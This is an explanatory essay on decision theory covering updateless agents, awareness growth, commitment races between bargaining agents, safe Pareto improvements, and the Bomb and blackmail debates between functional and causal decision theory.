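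Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject the rule because a discovery can affect how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. Suppose a doctor considers measles and flu equally likely until she sees a rash that every measles patient has but only one flu patient in a hundred does. The odds are now 100 to 1 in favour of measles. She then learns of an allergy that gives one person in ten the same rash. About 11% of flu patients would then have the rash, so the odds fall to about 9 to 1. This kind of case is less of a problem for an open-minded updateless agent, because it revises the prior it had before the rash, in which measles and flu can stay equally likely. Mahtani's and Pettigrew's examples are more troublesome because they affect the prior itself.

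To look for a better rule, Pettigrew worked out what six arguments for updating by conditioning imply about awareness growth. Two imply nothing, because the agent's prior contains no probabilities for the ways its awareness might grow. Another two require only that the prior be a weighted average of the beliefs the agent might end up with, so they permit a bizarre response to one discovery if an equally bizarre response to another would balance it. The last two require the agent to keep its old probabilities when a discovery merely subdivides old possibilities, which would forbid the reasonable response to learning about ordoliberals. They imply nothing when a discovery adds something outside the old possibilities.

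All six arguments also assume that the agent still accepts its old prior as a guide, and awareness growth often undermines this assumption. Pettigrew thinks people typically stop relying on part of their prior when they realise they would have set it differently had they known of the new possibility. They are then free to choose new starting probabilities and condition them on all their evidence. The open-minded agent of Macé and colleagues also chooses new starting probabilities, but it picks its policy without first conditioning on the evidence.

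Pettigrew does find a reason to give the new possibility some probability. Someone who gives each of the three original positions a probability of one third will pay £1 for a bet on each that returns £3 if it wins. Together the bets can't make a profit, and they lose £3 if Jan turns out to be a leftist, a possibility the bettor had never considered. By similar reasoning, Alice should give crazy predictors a probability above zero, but this doesn't help her choose between 1% and 50%.

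An agent could instead reserve some probability in advance for a catch-all, such as "a kind of predictor I haven't thought of". Many philosophers consider catch-alls defective. De Canson defends them in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* and argues that awareness growth consists in drawing finer distinctions among possibilities, which ordinary Bayesian theory handles well. If Alice had reserved 5%, she could assign crazy predictors a probability of at most 5%, so she would keep daring and the catch-all would have protected her from exploitation. But she would have had to choose the 5% when she knew even less about what it had to cover.

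An open-minded agent therefore has to choose p just when its commitment has become inconvenient, and few rules constrain the choice. Macé and colleagues suggest that the agent could hold general principles for assigning a prior to any set of possibilities and apply them whenever it becomes aware of new possibilities. This would limit wishful thinking, though they allow the principles to change as the agent reflects.

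### Whether a revocable commitment still works

In Chicken, being able to revoke a commitment hurts Alice only if she overestimates how likely the new possibility is. Critics of open-mindedness object more broadly that this power is simply a weakness, because a driver who throws the steering wheel away gains nothing if the other driver knows there is a spare. Compared with always daring, swerving after the discovery loses 1 against each normal predictor and gains 9 against each crazy one. If 2% of predictors are crazy but Alice settles on a p of one half, she gets −1 on average, while a closed-minded agent gets −0.2. If 30% are crazy, she still gets −1, but the closed-minded agent gets −3.

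Her rivals have reason to encourage that mistake. Agents could race to behave in startling ways so that others start taking such behaviour seriously. In principle, an open-minded agent has some protection, because its revised prior should ignore the fact that the predictor has just dared. But it is hard to judge how likely something should have seemed once it has happened.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, sees open-mindedness as a way to look for sensible partial commitments, but thinks the trade-off between learning and strategy remains. A commenter replied that if an agent knows a specific reason why staying open-minded would be harmful, its own standard can favour stopping, and that if it knows of no such reason, assuming that open-mindedness does more harm than good would be arbitrary.

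Yudkowsky's view that a sound agent never needs to fear information holds only for information that the agent's policy already covers. If an agent is unaware of a possibility, its policy doesn't cover discovering it. Alice, for example, does better against a normal predictor if she never thinks of a crazy one.

Yudkowsky also expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid commitment races by refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. If $5 is a fair share of $10 and someone demands $6, the other party should accept with a probability slightly below five sixths, so that the demand brings in less than $5 on average. Alice's randomised policy uses the same principle. Soto replies that agents may start with different ideas of what is fair, and that greater intelligence may not make those ideas converge. As a Go program improves, it beats people more easily, but not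 an equally improved copy of itself. Likewise, agents that get better at coordinating also get better at tricking one another.

DiGiovanni argued in a 2026 discussion under *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that refusing to give in to threats also deters only those who expect the refusal. It may be irrational to threaten someone who is known to refuse, but a rival may have committed to its threat earlier, when it expected the other side to give in.

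*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), whose title refers to artificial superintelligence, argues that agents don't need to hurry, because an agent has to commit before it looks at its rival's commitment but can think for as long as it likes first. Each side's commitment includes a penalty in case the two demands add up to more than the whole. It destroys whatever the other side takes beyond the share its own demand left over, plus another half a percentage point for each point by which it ends up short of its own demand. If both demand 51% of a pie, each ends up with 47%, but if both demand 60%, each ends up with only 20%.

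The post's author soon found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could make an exception for any rival that committed itself without knowing that anyone would make such an exception. This seems harmless, because the exception can't have encouraged the rival to commit. But if agents generally reason this way, a rival that blindly commits to an extreme demand wins after all, and the race to commit returns. The author now defends the penalty rule only as a way to keep small overlaps from turning into disasters.

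### Making clashes less costly

A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits someone and harms no one. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes *safe* Pareto improvements as changes to the way agents bargain that make all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version of the idea there in 2016, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

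Suppose two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can see what the other has done. If the resulting conflict destroys the resource, both get nothing. But suppose each had also agreed to renegotiate after a clash if the other had too. They could then settle on 40% each, which is what either would have got by giving in. Neither has lowered its original demand, so neither has lost bargaining power, and they don't need to agree on what is fair.

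A surrogate goal applies to threats rather than demands. An agent starts to care about something that didn't matter to it before, just enough that a rival would rather threaten that than the agent's real interests. The agent gives in to the new threat as often as it would have to the original one, so the rival has no reason to object. If the rival carries out the new threat, the damage is smaller.

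Making clashes less harmful can encourage larger demands. Suppose a bargainer thinks its rival is equally likely to demand 40% or 60%. If a clash leaves nothing, demanding 60% yields 30% on average, while demanding 40% yields a certain 40%. With the renegotiation clause, a clash yields 40%, so demanding 60% yields 50% on average. A rival that foresees this may refuse to take part in renegotiation. DiGiovanni therefore looks for conditions under which taking part doesn't raise anyone's demands. It is still unknown whether an agent's demands need only be independent of whether its rival takes part, or must also be independent of what the agent expects the rival to do.

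These devices would help Alice only against opponents that had also adopted them, and she would still need another way to choose p. Agents may also need to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments, which is hard to guarantee in a race. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no human to approve the change.

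One reader of the agenda asked why sufficiently capable AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni thinks they probably would, but that they or the people in charge of them might first rule it out by mistake. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test AI models for this kind of mistake.

The theory is still developing. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can verify only afterwards. It proves that determining whether such an improvement exists is NP-hard in some cases, and gives efficient methods for others. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports initial tests of AI models and work on a benchmark for reasoning about these improvements, but says a shortage of researchers is slowing the work.

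## Whether policy-level and act-level theories are rivals

Alice could avoid a crash by deciding that her prior had left something out. But even if the prior leaves nothing out, an agent's best policy may require an act that looks disastrous when the time comes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill describes such a case, called Bomb. He presents it as an objection to functional decision theory, but it is equally a problem for updateless decision theory.

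### A bomb in the better box

An agent must take one of two boxes. The Right box costs $100. The Left box is free, but it may hold a bomb that would burn the agent slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if she forecast that the agent would take Right, or nothing in Left if she forecast Left. Her forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent sees the bomb in Left and finds the predictor's note, which explains that she forecast Right. Nobody else is alive in the universe and the agent will never face another predictor, so its choice can't affect its reputation or any later forecast.

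MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter pointed out that this matters. If the simulation showed an empty Left box, the forecast depends only on what the agent does when Left is empty. An updateless agent can then plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The case is a problem for the agent only if the forecast concerns what it would do on seeing the bomb. Schmied (2026) rewrites the case to make this explicit in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*.

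Suppose the agent would give up D dollars to avoid burning to death. If Left is empty, the agent takes it, so the policies worth comparing differ only in what the agent does if it sees the bomb.

| On seeing the bomb | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty, no loss | The agent burns | D × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right | The agent sees the bomb and pays $100 | Left is empty, no loss | About $100 |

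Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than about $10²⁶. If D is $1 trillion, the expected loss from taking Left is a trillionth of a dollar. The result doesn't require such extreme accuracy from the predictor. If D is $10 million, taking Left is the better policy as long as the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases.

The agent in front of the bomb, however, must choose between burning to death and paying $100. MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who knows for certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. CDT and EDT satisfy the principle here, since both recommend Right. One could object that nobody should be completely certain of anything they observe, but MacAskill answers that a similar principle for near-certainty would support the same choice.

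Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, made the same kind of objection in 2018, before Bomb existed. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. But Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

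### What success is measured across

Defenders of policy-level choice usually appeal to results. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether parents should hide decision theory textbooks from their children, in case the children adopt the "correct" theory and do worse in life. In Bomb, nearly everyone who would take Left on seeing the bomb keeps their $100 because they never face one, while nearly everyone who would take Right pays.

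Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents one compares. Among agents who see a bomb, those who take Right all do better than those who take Left. Schwarz would test theories on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, and expects selfish followers of CDT generally to do better than selfish followers of FDT. Counting every agent the predictor might have met instead assumes the policy-level standard.

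Greene likens the comparison between acts and theories to a choice of what to vary in a drug trial. For a trial of theories to be fair, Greene requires that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, and that rewards may depend on what they would choose but not on which theory leads them to choose it. These conditions exclude cases of the kind Schwarz had suggested, in which someone punishes followers of FDT for following it, just as researchers would ignore a flu trial in which somebody poisoned all the patients who took the drug. The conditions also answer the complaint that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, because she rewards people she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. The predictor in Bomb is fair in the same sense.

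Even a fair trial doesn't always favour the policy-level theory. Greene's version of the trial counts the effects of adopting a theory, so it begins when the agent can first adopt one. If the predictor made her forecast before then, comparing how agents fare tests whatever produced them, not their own rationality. MacAskill says only that the predictor in Bomb is long dead, not when the prediction was made, so it is unclear whether Greene's argument would support taking Left. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every fair trial.

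Schwarz describes a case where following FDT seems to make people's lives worse. Someone is deciding whether to have children, which would make them miserable. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant remaining childless, they would probably not exist. They would rather exist in misery than not at all, so under FDT they should have children. A follower of CDT already exists whatever they decide, so they remain childless and are happier. A commenter objected that fathers' and children's choices cannot match perfectly, because the chain of ancestors must start somewhere. With an imperfect match, the commenter argued, FDT at least makes existing more likely. Schwarz had meant an imperfect match and still saw no sense in which followers of FDT did better. The disagreement depends partly on whether the average outcome for each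 theory's followers should include people who are never born.

An agent's success may also come from its preferences rather than its decision theory. Schwarz points out that a proud person might rather expose a blackmailer than pay, even if doing so ruined them. Such a person can follow CDT and still deter blackmail, because they prefer to refuse. For a world like ours, Schwarz would design an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems almost never arise.

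MacAskill doubts that FDT would succeed in most versions of Newcomb's problem. In his example, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take two, and the predictor goes by nationality alone. The predictor isn't running anything like the agent's decision function, so FDT would presumably treat the prediction as merely correlated with the agent's choice and take both boxes. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) replies that one-boxing must be correct once we assume that agent and predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. This defends FDT's answer where the assumption holds, but it doesn't hold in MacAskill's example.

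### Separate standards for acts and policies

According to MacAskill, the two sides disagree because they are evaluating different things. In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would lose to one who followed rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a theory can be correct about what makes an act right without being a good procedure for choosing acts. MacAskill regards CDT and EDT as standards for acts, whereas in the argument from success, FDT is a procedure for an agent to run. On this reading, FDT isn't a rival to CDT or EDT.

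The proposed reconciliation is global expected utility theory, which applies one standard to everything. The right act is the one with the highest expected utility, and so is the right rule, character or disposition. MacAskill favours a causal version. On this version, betraying the other prisoner in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperative person is the right sort of person to be, provided that others can tell what sort of person one is. In Bomb, the theory implies that an agent looking at the bomb should take Right, although before the forecast it would have been better to be disposed to take Left. MacAskill rejects Parfit's phrase "rational irrationality" for this combination because it is the disposition that is rational and the act it produces that is irrational, so no single thing is both.

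Which procedure is best then depends on the facts. MacAskill imagines a parent who hopes their child will adopt a good decision theory. If the child will face boxes filled by a long-dead predictor, a parent who doesn't know what is in them should hope the child follows EDT or FDT, but a parent who has looked inside should hope the child follows CDT. None of these theories is the best procedure for people, since nobody could carry out the calculations all day, and MacAskill expects the answer for an AI to be similarly messy.

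Cole Wyeth draws the boundaries differently in *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. Action theory asks which act is best, and treats the agent as separate from the rest of the world. Policy theory asks which policy is best when the world may respond to the policy itself as well as to the acts it produces. Agent theory asks what it would be best to build, taking account of the machine it must run on. The best thing to build need not be intelligent, and may be a boat if a flood is coming.

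Wyeth thinks that action theory has been by far the most useful of the three, with applications throughout economics and reinforcement learning, and knows of no practical application of policy theory in industry. That judgement fits a narrow definition of policy theory. Kydland and Prescott's argument for binding governments to rules also concerns a world that responds to policies, and many countries have reorganised their central banks partly because of it. The advice to follow the best policy without any means of commitment has no established application.

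Separating the question about dispositions from the question about acts removes a good deal of confusion. The two standards are compatible as evaluations, but no agent facing the bomb can satisfy both, because it must take either Left or Right. If it has acquired the disposition that global CDT recommends, it will take Left, which is a mistake by global CDT's standard for acts. If it can still follow the theory's advice about acts, it will take Right, and a good predictor would have foreseen that.

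### Commitment theory

Schmied accepts the conflict and proposes a separate theory for each side. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent facing a blackmailer who forecasts well should commit in advance not to pay, if it can. Schmied therefore suggests making a single "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Decision theory would still be the study of which acts are rational, while "commitment theory" would be the study of what the great commitment covers, including acts that are irrational according to decision theory. The agent in Bomb would take Left out of loyalty to its past self, without having to believe that doing so is rational or can change the past.

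Commitment theory addresses only whether to choose as one would have chosen before the observation, so it can be combined with either CDT or EDT.

Schmied has two objections to global CDT. The first is that it gives separate verdicts on rules, characters and dispositions, whereas commitment theory has one principle. The second is that it seems to fail in a counterfactual mugging whose coin could only have landed tails, like the one that used a digit of π. Someone who learns the result before forming any relevant disposition will see no benefit in being disposed to pay, because they no longer take heads into account. The great commitment would require payment, because it is meant to cover situations that nobody anticipated.

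Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, but it is less safe than that suggests. One reader asked whether reading the post had committed them to always demanding $9 when dividing $10. "Whatever it would have been good to precommit to" leaves open what rivals are doing and which prior determines what is good, and these are the questions that get agents in a commitment race into trouble. A causal reasoner also has no reason to extend the commitment to forecasts made before it, since it can't influence them. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for people, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail. Schmied also says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment if it meant dying.

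Wei Dai objected in the comments that the proposal gives up the word "rational" too soon. Dai hopes for an account of rationality on which agents should always do what is rational, and thinks people should rule out such an account before they talk about forcing their future selves to be irrational. Schmied answered that one could instead speak of two sides of rationality. Schmied doesn't fully believe in commitment theory, and offers it mainly as a way to reach agreement on what to do. Schmied thinks that anyone defending Left as the correct decision eventually has to make metaphysical claims, for instance about whether the scene with the bomb is real.

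### Decision problems as tests

Abram Demski treats policy-level and act-level theories as rivals. In a reply under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski said that a decision problem should always come with a definite way of putting agents into it. Bomb includes an error rate, so it implies a range of cases in which the forecast might have been right or wrong. Demski would judge agents by how they do across that range, which is what expected utility under the prior measures.

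MacAskill had objected that this standard ignores evidence. Suppose someone's prior was that they would prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both they prefer hummus. Judging by the prior seems to mean choosing avocado. Demski replied that, judged by the prior, the policy of taking whichever sandwich one turns out to like is better than always taking avocado. As with the umbrella, the two standards agree because nothing in the world responds to the policy.

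Demski has since developed the idea of putting an agent into a problem. A decision-point consists of an agent's beliefs and preferences at one moment and the acts available to it. Philosophers who see decision theory as a source of good advice usually treat a decision-point as the whole problem. Demski takes the standpoint of a designer, who treats a decision problem as a test. The test takes a decision procedure as input, runs it at one or more decision-points, and outputs a complete history. The procedure's internal workings are hidden from the test, but a predictor inside the test can query the procedure with hypothetical questions.

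Under this definition, some agents don't fit some problems. In the smoking lesion problem, statistics are supposed to link a person's smoking to cancer. But an agent that follows CDT will smoke whether or not it has the lesion, and if it knows this, it can't believe that its own smoking is a sign of cancer. Demski thinks it is unfair to criticise a theory for failing a test in which the agent was given false information, and proposes two ways to define accurate information.

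Observation calibration requires that, whenever the procedure receives an observation, the beliefs supplied with it match the true probabilities given that observation. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes can meet this condition, because a two-boxer facing a perfect predictor never really sees the million, and the condition does not apply to observations with probability zero.

Subjective-state calibration also counts the predictor's hypothetical questions. The agent's beliefs must be accurate across all the occasions, real or imagined, on which it is consulted in the test with those beliefs. The predictor may ask a two-boxer what it would do if the box *appeared* full, but not what it would do given that the box is full, because it isn't. The agent must also know that the predictor may be imagining the situation. This favours theories that update, since an agent that suspects it is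 in a simulation can often choose well act by act. But the definition must then include an answer to the dispute about self-locating belief, and Demski counts this requirement against it.

Under observation calibration, the agent in Bomb can correctly believe that it faces a real bomb, and taking Left still has the better average result across the whole test. Under subjective-state calibration, an agent with a policy of taking Left should believe that the bomb it sees is almost certainly simulated, because it so rarely meets a real one. If it cares about what happens to the original agent, it has no reason to switch to Right. But an agent with a policy of taking Right sees the bomb once in the simulation and, almost always, once in reality. If it gives each a probability of one half, a chance to save the original agent $100 isn't worth an even chance of burning. Each policy therefore looks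 right to the agent that holds it, and act-by-act reasoning doesn't select the better one.

As in the counterfactual mugging, a purely selfish agent would reason differently, and here it would take Right in either case. The commenter who asked what the simulation saw thinks people plausibly have such selfish values. On this view, Bomb may be a sound objection to UDT as advice for people but not as a design for an AI, which needn't have them.

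Demski regards observation calibration as the more general condition but doesn't rule out that the two are equally general. If we accept it and judge procedures by their average results, UDT is optimal, and Demski concludes that the theories aren't merely answering different questions. Contrary to Demski's rule, Schwarz thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it. Critics can also draw on David Lewis, a leading causal theorist, who held that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and may not know how they tend to choose. Demski thinks this makes sense for an adviser but not for a designer, who has no reason to build in such flaws, but grants that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances and that a realistic theory would replace calibration with guarantees about what an agent can learn.

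MacAskill or Wyeth could accept the construction and say that it favours the best procedure because it tests procedures. They could still ask their original question, which is whether the same test should settle which act is right.

### Decisions that work against one another

Demski answers that a single agent's choices belong together. An animal's skin, teeth and heart serve shared purposes, and people recognise something as an agent largely because its parts and decisions do the same. Good advice shouldn't make those decisions conflict. On one precise definition, an agent's decisions conflict if another procedure would be better by the preferences at some decision-points and no worse by the preferences at any other. The decisions of the two numbered copies who both chose A and got nothing conflict in this sense, because each copy would have preferred the policy that gave both of them $10.

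The principle is weaker than UDT. Taking Right in Bomb passes the test if we go by the preferences of an agent that believes the bomb is real, because that agent would be worse off taking Left. Refusing to pay in the counterfactual mugging passes for the same reason. Demski accepts that the principle may permit both updating and updateless agents, depending on what they care about. As in Geometric UDT, an agent could let the coin's actual result partly determine its values, and then refuse to pay. The details are unfinished, but Demski has conceded much of what defenders of act-level choice wanted.

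Demski also acknowledges that UDT needs information that CDT and EDT don't. CDT and EDT can be applied using only the agent's beliefs at the decision-point, although for CDT these must include beliefs about causes. UDT also requires the prior, which the test doesn't supply. In Soto's example, two agents saw the same coin land tails but had started with different priors. Under UDT, one should pay and the other should refuse. Under CDT and EDT, both should refuse, and neither prior is needed to work this out.

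Each observation-calibrated problem therefore has an updateless procedure that is best for it, but no single procedure is best for all of them. Demski considers this a real disadvantage. It is small for an artificial agent whose design already includes a prior, and larger for agents that come to describe the world in new terms, as people and AIs may have to do to trust one another. One possible remedy is to give the agent a prior at each decision-point, alongside its current beliefs. The prior could then change from one decision to the next, which would make the agent open-mindedly updateless.
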